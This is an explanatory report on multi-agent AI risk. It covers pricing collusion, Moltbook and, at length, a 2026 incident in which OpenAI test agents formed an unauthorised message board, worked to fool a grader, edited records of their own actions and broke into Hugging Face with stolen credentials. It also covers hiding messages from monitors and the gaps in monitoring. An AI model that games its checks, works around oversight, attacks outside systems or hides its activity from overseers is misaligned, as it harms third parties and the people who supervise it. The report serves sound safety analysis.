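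Adding sellers did not always prevent collusion either. In a run with four language-model agents, attempts to raise the price failed at first, but from round 74 all four charged the ceiling price. In another run, three agents kept raising the price and undercutting one another. These single runs cannot show the effect of market size, but they do show that a company could not tell from the model or its instructions alone whether its agent would collude. Bichler and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole system against different kinds of rival.

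### Conventions and division of labour

Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate if they follow different rules. Driving is safe when everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, but not when some do each. Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, which they describe as the rule in India. Together, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only two. Both specialised models followed their training, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

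Communication usually solves this sort of problem. One agent can announce what it will do and the others can follow, because no agent gains by lying when they all have the same goal. But agents may not have time to talk before they meet an ambulance, or may not realise that they need to agree on anything.

Conventions can also develop through repeated interaction. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Köster and colleagues in which agents learned conventions by trial and error and could switch from one to another. Some agents accepted a worse result for themselves when coordination required it.

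Agents can also divide up work without a manager. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models ran simulated firms and repeatedly chose how much of several products to sell. The firms had lasting memory but could not message one another. They still came to specialise in different products, which limited competition between them.

Splitting up a market is much simpler than splitting up a complicated project, where each agent's work depends on what the others produce. People have often organized such projects, as OpenAI's staff did for the work on the Navier–Stokes problem. The collaboration between OpenAI's agents on a message board in July 2026 is an important case because no person set up the collaboration.

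### How an aim could pass from one agent to another

To adopt another agent's goal, an agent must receive the goal in some form, keep it in memory, and act on it. Fish and colleagues' experiment with replaced notes supports the last step, since a single sentence changed an agent's prices. The researchers inserted that sentence, but another agent could have a similar effect if it could write to a file or forum that the first agent reads. The experiment measured only the next price, so it does not show that the agent would have kept the aim or passed it on.

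Supervisors might not see an aim spreading among agents. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers told language models to hide messages in ordinary text while an equally capable model watched. Without special training, GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and the older GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time.

How widely an aim spreads depends on how many other agents each new holder passes it to. If the average is 1.2, 100 agents with the aim lead to about 620 new holders in the tenth round of passing it on. If the average is 0.8, they lead to only about 11, and the aim soon dies out. A supervisor may therefore be able to stop an aim from spreading by reducing how much agents read from one another or how long they remember it, without blocking every message.

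### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Its agents commonly ran on OpenClaw, the software that had deleted Summer Yue's emails. Within days, agents on the site appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete in manifestos, and started inventing a private language. This would have been a striking example of agents adopting goals from one another if no person had prompted it.

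However, people probably started much of the activity on Moltbook. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February but had weak or no checks on whether agents or people ran the accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers traced the claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts. A security flaw also let people post as any agent.

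Li estimated human involvement from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. A person who prompts it to post will disrupt this rhythm. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. For example, gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.3.

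Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li treats as a sign of autonomy. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which Li treats as a sign of human influence, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral phenomena on the site and found that none started with a clearly autonomous agent.

Timing is an imperfect measure of human involvement because technical faults could make an autonomous agent post irregularly, and a person could schedule posts at regular intervals. Li also looked for signs of human involvement in the content of posts and the profiles of the agents' owners, but neither matched the timing results. A 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, provides better support for the timing measure. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, well above the overall share.

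Even a regular posting rhythm shows only that nobody prompted each post, not that the agent chose what to pursue, because every agent also followed a configuration file that gave it a personality.

Agents on Moltbook interacted much less than the headlines suggested. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that 93.5% of comments received no reply during the platform's first three and a half days. With so few replies, agents could hardly have spread goals far through conversation. Copying was more common, with 34.1% of messages exactly duplicating popular templates, but an agent can copy a message without acting on it.

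The evidence that conventions formed on Moltbook is stronger. *MoltNet* (2026), which tracked 148,000 agents for about a month, finds that agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them. But the data overlap with the two weeks Li studied, so some of the apparent conformity may reflect people steering many accounts in the same way. *MoltNet* also finds that agents often did not behave like the personalities they declared. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

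### How groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of multi-agent systems by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | What happens | Bakery example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to work together | Two agents at one bakery each leave the yeast order to the other |
| Conflict | Agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would be better for all | Agents at rival bakeries hoard flour until the mill runs out |
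| Collusion | Agents cooperate when people do not want them to | Agents at rival bakeries keep bread prices high |

They also list seven risk factors that make these failures more likely. Agents may know different things (information asymmetries) or be unable to make believable promises (commitment and trust). A small change in one agent or connection can affect a whole network (network effects), and training or competition can favour harmful behaviour (selection pressures). Agents that react to one another can create feedback loops (destabilising dynamics). In 2011, for instance, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other's prices until a biology textbook was listed at about $24 million. A group may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has (emergent agency), and attackers can exploit the connections between agents (multi-agent security).

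In experiments, older models often coordinated poorly. In a 2024 test called GovSim, groups of agents shared a resource, such as the fish in a lake. The resource would last if each agent limited its use, but even the best of 15 models preserved it in only 54% of cases. In another 2024 experiment, five language models played the leaders of simulated countries, and all five escalated conflicts in some form, even when peaceful options were available.

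These models were far weaker than those of December 2026, so the failure rates are out of date. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another. They do not expect conflict and collusion to decline in the same way, because these come from the agents' incentives. More capable agents could be better at exploiting a shared resource or keeping a cartel together.

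### Well-behaved agents in badly behaved groups

A group of agents can do harm even if each one serves its own user faithfully. Suppose five bakeries each use an AI agent to order flour from the same mill. Each bakery needs 20 tonnes a week, and the mill can supply 100. When orders exceed the supply, the mill shares out the flour in proportion to the orders. If four agents order 30 tonnes to be safe and the fifth orders only 20, the fifth bakery gets about 14 tonnes, so its agent has good reason to order 30 as well. If it does, each bakery gets the 20 tonnes it needs, but the mill receives orders for 150 tonnes and may expand to meet demand that does not exist. Replacing any one agent with a more loyal one would not prevent this.

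*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers must look at how agents behave together. In its example, agents for a charity, two governments and a delivery company organise medical aid after an earthquake. All four parties want the aid delivered, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants to put its own citizens first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents could reach an agreement that completes the task and satisfies the most powerful parties but leaves some of the worst-affected people without help.

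Carichon and colleagues also draw on research about human groups to suggest that agents could develop problems similar to those of people, who may defer to a confident leader, conform to a bad decision, or feel less responsible when others are involved. They report no experiment of their own, and a language model may not have the fears and loyalties that cause this behaviour in people. The flour example supports their main claim better because it depends only on the agents' incentives.

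Greater intelligence might not make AI agents cooperate better. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which AI booking systems reserve restaurant tables their users may not need. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and pricing systems respond to the false demand. The restaurants end up fully booked but with empty tables, even though every system has worked as intended. On a much larger scale, similar interactions could help cause humans to lose control of an economy.

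Trivedi and colleagues blame a common assumption in AI training, that the world will not change in response to the system. In a Markov decision process, the model used in the power-seeking theorems, the chance of moving from one state to another depends only on the current state and the chosen action. When other people and agents react to a system's general strategy, that chance also depends on the strategy. For example, a booking system that has learned to exploit a pattern gives restaurants a reason to change the pattern, so what it learned in training becomes less useful for predicting what happens next. Trivedi and colleagues expect this effect to grow as systems become more capable.

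This does not conflict with the evidence that pricing agents cooperate easily, because Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society reaches good outcomes and avoids bad ones. Sellers that collude against their customers cooperate with each other but fail to cooperate in this wider sense.

Their argument partly depends on how they define the system. In the extreme case, they imagine a superintelligence that can predict everything except how others will respond to it, so its failure is unsurprising. Real language models learn from text full of bargaining, rivalry and retaliation. Fish and colleagues' agents took the risk of price wars into account without special training against other sellers, and this helped them keep prices high. Models trained in the usual way can therefore anticipate at least some responses.

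## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another, set up a message board and spent several days on shared projects. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. No person had asked them to work together or to attack anyone. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

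Most of the evidence comes from two investigations published on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the events and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

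### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit flaws in software. Each of its 898 tasks specifies a program and a flaw in it, which the agent must exploit to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, and some of the agents ran for days. Each agent had its own sandbox, with no internet access and no approved way to contact the others. OpenAI had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards it uses in its products to measure the most the models could do.

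About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The company had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available in a more restricted form.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to complete using the specified flaw. This was unintentional, and happened because it can be hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable. An agent given an impossible task could only fail, give up or cheat.

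### From one note to a message board

The message board began with a request during training. On 12 May, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not download. It had access to a shared store of software packages and guessed that other agents might see a file left there, so it left a note asking anyone who found the database file to upload it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent thought this probably wouldn't work. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own.

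In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access, but the company did not grasp what this meant. It missed another chance to do so on 27 June, when a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A week later, the agents' heavy use of the store crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt it on 6 July, which wiped the messages as a side effect, and restarted the tests the next day. The company says the people leading this response did not know about the board or its significance, so what the on-call staff had learned on 27 June apparently never reached them. In terms of the supervision loop, OpenAI's staff had observed the behaviour twice and misjudged it both times.

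Wiping the board removed the messages but did not change the research model, which had trained while agents were using the board. On 8 July, agents found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt store. One of them, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Others soon noticed, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" in its reasoning when it discovered the board.

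Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. As far as Wijk and colleagues can tell, an agent that simply submitted this flag would have received a perfect score, because OpenAI's grader did not check how the agent had obtained it. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would also read the record of their actions and fail any that had cheated. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag. Much of their work over the next few days was an attempt to fool the check they expected.

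### Assignments, holds and vetoes

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget for working on it. It took the name PHASEONE followed by a suffix that OpenAI has redacted. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes so it could take over the research. The new agent reasoned that the agents should find a way to delegate and "not own everything", and began handing out work.

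The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, most of them about making a cheated answer look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July, falling to about 5% by 11 July. The agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that could be traced to the coordinator. It was influential but did not control the board alone, because other agents sent most of the assignments and were already pursuing many of the same projects.

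The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment and files. An agent could call a "hold" to make others wait, "veto" a plan, or name itself the "owner" of a job. One team had agreed that only one member could change a shared file. The file disappeared and its owner did not answer. Another member had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked at how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file when nobody did. The owner later thanked it.

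The rules did not always work. One agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence as permission. Another complained that an agent was blocking its work and had ignored repeated requests to pause.

Mailboxes show how a convention could spread. On 9 July, one agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent created one, apparently independently, because the main board had become too crowded. Other agents used this mailbox and made their own. Later, an agent copied the idea after seeing another agent's mailbox, and its own collected 124 entries. Wijk and colleagues count about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

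That day, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Agents then started signing important messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. By the end of the day, nineteen agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

Within days, these agents had a signal, a reason to cooperate, shared conventions and a division of labour. Nearly all of them ran on the same model and many had similar tasks, an advantage that rival pricing agents may lack. Wijk and colleagues suggest this is one reason the agents could often understand messages that seem to contain too little context. Agents from different companies might have taken longer to organise themselves.

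### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the projects needed agents to run experiments that could ruin their own chances. On 9 July, for example, one agent urged another to try forcing its environment to restart, which might cause a permanent crash. The second agent had little budget left and agreed. It announced the experiment and never posted again. Other agents concluded it was gone for good and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

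Later, the coordinator assigned some agents to recruit volunteers for such experiments, especially agents near the end of their budgets. Recruiters were sometimes insistent. When one agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours, another told it that its score was already lost and that the information would save "hundreds". The reluctant agent reasoned that its gut feeling was against running the experiment, but that fairness and the benefit to others favoured it. It appears to have gone ahead.

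Many of the volunteers believed they were poisoned, so they thought they had little to lose. Suppose an agent gives itself a 1% chance of passing, and thinks a risky experiment has a 1% chance of helping 200 others to pass. Volunteering would lower its own expected passes by 0.01 and raise the others' by two. An agent that cared only about its own score would refuse, but it would accept if it valued another agent's pass at more than 0.5% of its own. These sacrifices are evidence that the agents cared about one another's success, but they may have cared only a little.

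An agent called 49903 proposed that agents secretly collect information about the grading process after submitting their answers, when they could no longer benefit from it themselves. Several agents tried this, but 49903 put its own task first. Just before submitting, it judged that its own version carried too much risk for too little benefit, and removed it.

### The turn to Hugging Face

The agents became interested in Hugging Face because it might hold earlier attempts at similar tests, which could show how the grader worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. By 13 July, agents had used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and copy private data.

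After an agent showed on 11 July that it could get in, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%, although some may have taken part only briefly. New coordinators emerged and divided the work into "lanes". Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most of these agents gave more than one reason.

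| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the grader | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| Having received an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail, so small differences mean little. The investigations disagree about the importance of the top two reasons. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think that learning about the grader was the more important motive, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Their AI system judged that about 60 of the 100 agents were mainly interested in the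 grader, and about 30 in solutions or other attempts.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped, including the attack's leading coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Between then and 19 July, agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. Agents running on a different internal model also found and used material that earlier agents had left behind.

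Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs after an alert about unusual activity on its own systems. On 20 July, it found evidence that its agents might be responsible for the break-in, and it said so publicly on 21 July, 70 days after the first note.

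### Agents that objected

Wijk and colleagues used AI to search a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, which record individual agents' reasoning and actions, for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended. Agents often wrote that they understood this. The researchers found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

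A few agents refused to join. One saw another agent's malicious activity on Hugging Face and decided to avoid it. OpenAI quotes others that described the attack as unethical and walked away. One agent that joined decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because it thought that would be a serious ethical risk, but it kept using credentials it had no right to.

The agents also blocked one another at least once. One agent found it could send email from a system the group had broken into, and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent obeyed. The vetoing agent posted under the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, so it had apparently helped to start a break-in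 itself.

This suggests that the agents still had some ethical limits but applied them unevenly. They may have learned a stronger rule against deceiving a person than against attacking a server. Another explanation is that the email came up as an open question, while the attack was already under way with hundreds of participants.

Approval from another agent could also override an agent's doubts. In an example from OpenAI, an agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second had no authority to give it.

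A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none of them did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no easy way to report and did not look for one. Some instead raised their concerns on the message board with the agents that were causing the problem.

### Four causes

OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

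Reward hacking gave the agents something to work on together. Under their instructions, only the specified flaw counted, but they looked for ways to pass without it. In Anthropic's simulation of the attack, only the model trained to reward-hack went ahead, which supports this explanation.

The evidence for persistence is stronger. Of the 898 tasks, 198 were ones that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The 22% is lower than the developers' estimate of the share of tasks that are impossible, perhaps because a model can sometimes find the right flag without using the specified flaw. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

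Unauthorised communication turned these separate failures into a joint effort. An agent working alone might have tried to cheat and got nowhere, but on the board it could use one agent's discovery and continue work that another had left unfinished. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. They also note that the group never found a general way to fool the grader, which was its aim, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

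The effort continued partly because agents adopted goals from their peers. OpenAI found that some agents shifted from pursuing what would help with their own tasks to gaining access and collecting credentials for the group. One noted that its task had started as a security exercise and had since "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

These causes probably depended on one another. An impossible task made an agent search, and its persistence kept it searching until it reached the board, where it found new work. Removing the impossible tasks alone might have prevented this incident, but it would not have removed the model's habit of leaving messages for other agents, which had begun in training on quite different tasks.

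### What rose during training

OpenAI reviewed the research model's training records using AI monitors that read the model's reasoning. It found that agents had increasingly learned to cheat and to probe the systems around them. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original and copied it into its answer, though it had briefly wondered whether this was allowed. The answer received a high reward, so training strengthened the behaviour.

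In the training run that OpenAI examined for unauthorised communication, the overall rate stayed about the same, but the more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A supervisor who only counted cases would therefore not have seen that the behaviour was getting worse.

OpenAI thinks this communication started as a side effect of legitimate training. It trains models to delegate work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool, and rewards them when this helps. The company believes the models then carried the habit over to settings without the tool. An agent might leave itself a note in a shared system, and another agent would find it and learn that other agents were present.

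This account of how the behaviour arose is plausible, but OpenAI has shown only that it increased during training and appeared again in July. A stronger test would be to compare two similar models, one trained with the collaboration tool and one without. Anthropic searched its own training records and found no comparable rise in biased reasoning, so the problem may not worsen during every company's training.

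### Which goals the agents set for themselves

Most of the agents' aims in this case were subgoals they had chosen, such as learning how the grader worked or getting into Hugging Face, because they expected these to help them pass their tests.

The case also gives good evidence of adopted goals, while earlier experiments had given almost none. Agents took assignments from the coordinator, passed them on and sometimes carried them out at the expense of their own tasks. The clearest examples are the poisoned agents, which kept working so that others could pass even though they thought they no longer could themselves. OpenAI's training may have encouraged this. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and so may have treated messages on the board as instructions.

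Neither investigation identifies an independent final goal. The goals the agents adopted grew out of trying to pass tests that people had given them, and the whole effort was aimed at getting passing scores. The pursuit of a passing score is harder to classify, because faking a pass followed no instruction. If the agents valued the score for its own sake, training had given them a final goal that nobody intended. These runs cannot show whether they did, because every agent had a task that a passing score appeared to complete.

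### How reliable the outside investigation is

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI set the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards were adequate or how well OpenAI had responded. The takeover of OpenAI's own cluster came after the period examined. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited the investigators to thirty direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

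The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. They say these concerns affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. The inquiry was more independent than OpenAI's own, but much less independent than one whose investigators could choose their questions and publish whatever they found.

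The investigation's findings also depended on how much access OpenAI gave the researchers. During the first visit, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, which turned out to cover roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI provided about 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The researchers learned only then that some agents had made small changes to the records of their own actions. To check the larger set, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to identify the agent that had written each one. They found a likely author for 99.

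No team could have read all this material in six days, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One analysis did not make clear that an agent had deliberately written a harmless-sounding description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The researchers found no sign that the AI analysts had lied, but are not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

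Some of these findings are therefore better supported than others. The number of messages comes from a direct copy of the board, and the investigators could read individual messages. The statistics on motives depend much more on AI judgements. The finding that almost no agents considered telling a human also relies on an AI search, which could have missed some cases, but it would have had to miss a great many to change the overall conclusion.

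OpenAI has kept some facts private, including some details of how it trained and used the research model, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* on the day the investigations appeared. The missing information makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether other models are likely to behave the same way.

### An outlier or a warning

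OpenAI (2026) first described the case on 21 July as a security incident during model evaluation. In August, its technical report described misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages that drew agents away from their goals. In a shorter account published the same day, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

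Both descriptions can be right, because the full combination was unusual even though its parts were not. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, while training on ordinary tasks. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved generally tended to create improvised message boards, and other companies' agents have reportedly made them too. An organisation that runs enough agents will eventually see rare combinations of such behaviours.

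OpenAI's main reassuring evidence comes from a test it created after the incident. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. If this result holds up, fairly simple measures made a large improvement, which suggests that ordinary users face much less risk than these tests imply.

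But a 100-fold reduction for each agent doesn't make a large group safe. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of starting a harmful collaboration. On average, 20 will do so. If each agent's chance falls 100-fold, the average drops to 0.2, but there is still about an 18% chance that at least one will. One may be enough, because a single agent's request started the main board. OpenAI also has a reason to keep testing models without the usual safeguards, because it needs to know what they can do. The protection would then be missing in the kind of test where this incident happened.

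The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that OpenAI's employees made safety decisions at every step, including how to supervise an unreleased model, what to do when they discovered agents coordinating, and how soon to restart the tests. The record supports this. A security alert on 27 June reached staff, who found the message board and let the run continue. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but better monitoring would have helped only if staff had judged the alerts differently.

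Hugging Face's chief executive called the attack unprecedented and asked for an equally unprecedented response. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026), the requests included $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence and the release of details for others in the industry to study. The August publications partly meet the request for details.

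### OpenAI's response

OpenAI shut down the family of research models by 23 July, except for one version that it found and stopped on 29 July. It restricted access to the models' files. It also paused some of its AI training for two weeks, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In late August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

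OpenAI has isolated its test environments more strictly and reduced their internet access. It now requires AI monitors to read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever those models use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default is now to pause, whereas on 27 June a run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The company is also writing clearer rules about who must respond to an incident and who can approve a restart.

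Monitoring the agents' reasoning might have worked well here because they wrote openly about cheating, and the searches found no attempts to disguise their reasoning. Monitoring may work less well when a model convinces itself that it is doing nothing wrong, as Claude Mythos 5 seems to have done in Anthropic's tests.

OpenAI's changes to training correspond to the four causes. It is rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping or asking for clarification, which addresses both cheating and excessive persistence. Similar exercises reduced biased reasoning in Anthropic's models. OpenAI is also teaching models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original task when other agents try to persuade them otherwise.

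Teaching a model to distrust other agents may be harder than teaching it to stop, because OpenAI still wants its agents to work together. An agent must learn to accept a reasonable request made through the official tool, refuse the same request on an improvised board, and recognise a bad goal even when it comes through an approved channel. The agent that accepted "GO" as authorisation had already concluded that the attack was wrong. It needed to give more weight to that judgement, and to the limits people had set, than to another agent's permission.

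## Noticing, stopping and undoing what unsupervised agents do

When training and isolation fail, people have to notice the harm that agents are doing, stop the agents and repair the damage. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was slow to notice and missed one version of the research model when it shut the others down. Neither company could undo the copying of private data.

### The time it takes to notice

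*Detection lag* is the time between an agent's first harmful act and a person becoming aware of it, and it can be short. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. With the same delays, a bakery's purchasing agent that placed one order a minute would place 18 orders before a person noticed and 150 more before it was stopped, so instant detection would prevent only about a tenth of them.

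The lag was much longer in the Hugging Face case, at nine or ten days, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*.

With many agents, alarms can come in faster than people can review them. Suppose a company's 50 agents take 3,000 actions an hour and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, or 30 an hour. A reviewer who needs five minutes for each alarm can clear 12 an hour, so after eight hours 144 are waiting, which is another 12 hours' work. A real alarm that arrives then will wait until the next day unless the monitor can rank it above the others. Three reviewers could keep up, but the company would need more reviewers as it added agents.

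Harm that crosses company boundaries is even harder to recognise. Hugging Face could see an attack but not its source, while OpenAI had the agents' records but did not connect them with the attack. No single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts were appointed by the UN General Assembly.

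Suppose 20 companies each see a certain kind of failure once every five years on average. Each company has about a 2% chance of seeing it at least twice in a given year, so it will probably treat the failure as a one-off. An organisation that received reports from all 20 would have about a 91% chance of seeing it at least twice in that year.

### How much the monitors see

Monitors can only catch what they cover, and they can miss some of that. METR estimated that 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). In a METR assessment of four AI companies earlier in the year, monitors caught over 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of METR's findings. These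 figures come from different exercises, but as a rough illustration, a monitor that covered 75% to 94% of traffic and caught 80% of the harmful actions in it would catch 60% to 75% overall.

Outsiders have trouble judging how well AI companies monitor their models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

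The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their doubts about the monitoring still deserve weight because they had seen evidence that readers of the public report had not.

After the summer's incidents, AI companies moved quickly to isolate their agents better. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that AI's abilities have grown faster than the ability to detect a loss of control, and that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see. A spending limit on the bakery's agent, for instance, caps the loss but does not show the manager that one mill now gets all the orders. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the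 Hugging Face investigators, calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments because, she says, agents with the same motives will be much better at finding holes in six months.

Containment limits the damage an agent can do before anyone detects the problem. Detection is still necessary, because a company that doesn't know an agent has escaped will not respond.

### Warning signs before an incident

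Some researchers try to measure how close a model is to causing a loss of control before it does any harm. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in February 2026, lists indicators for this. The institute's later *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* compares those indicators with the summer's incidents, and classifies a Claude model's use of real outside systems as unauthorised resource acquisition.

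In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn such signs into a score by measuring three factors.

| Factor | What the tests look for |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, sycophancy |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, hacking ability, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
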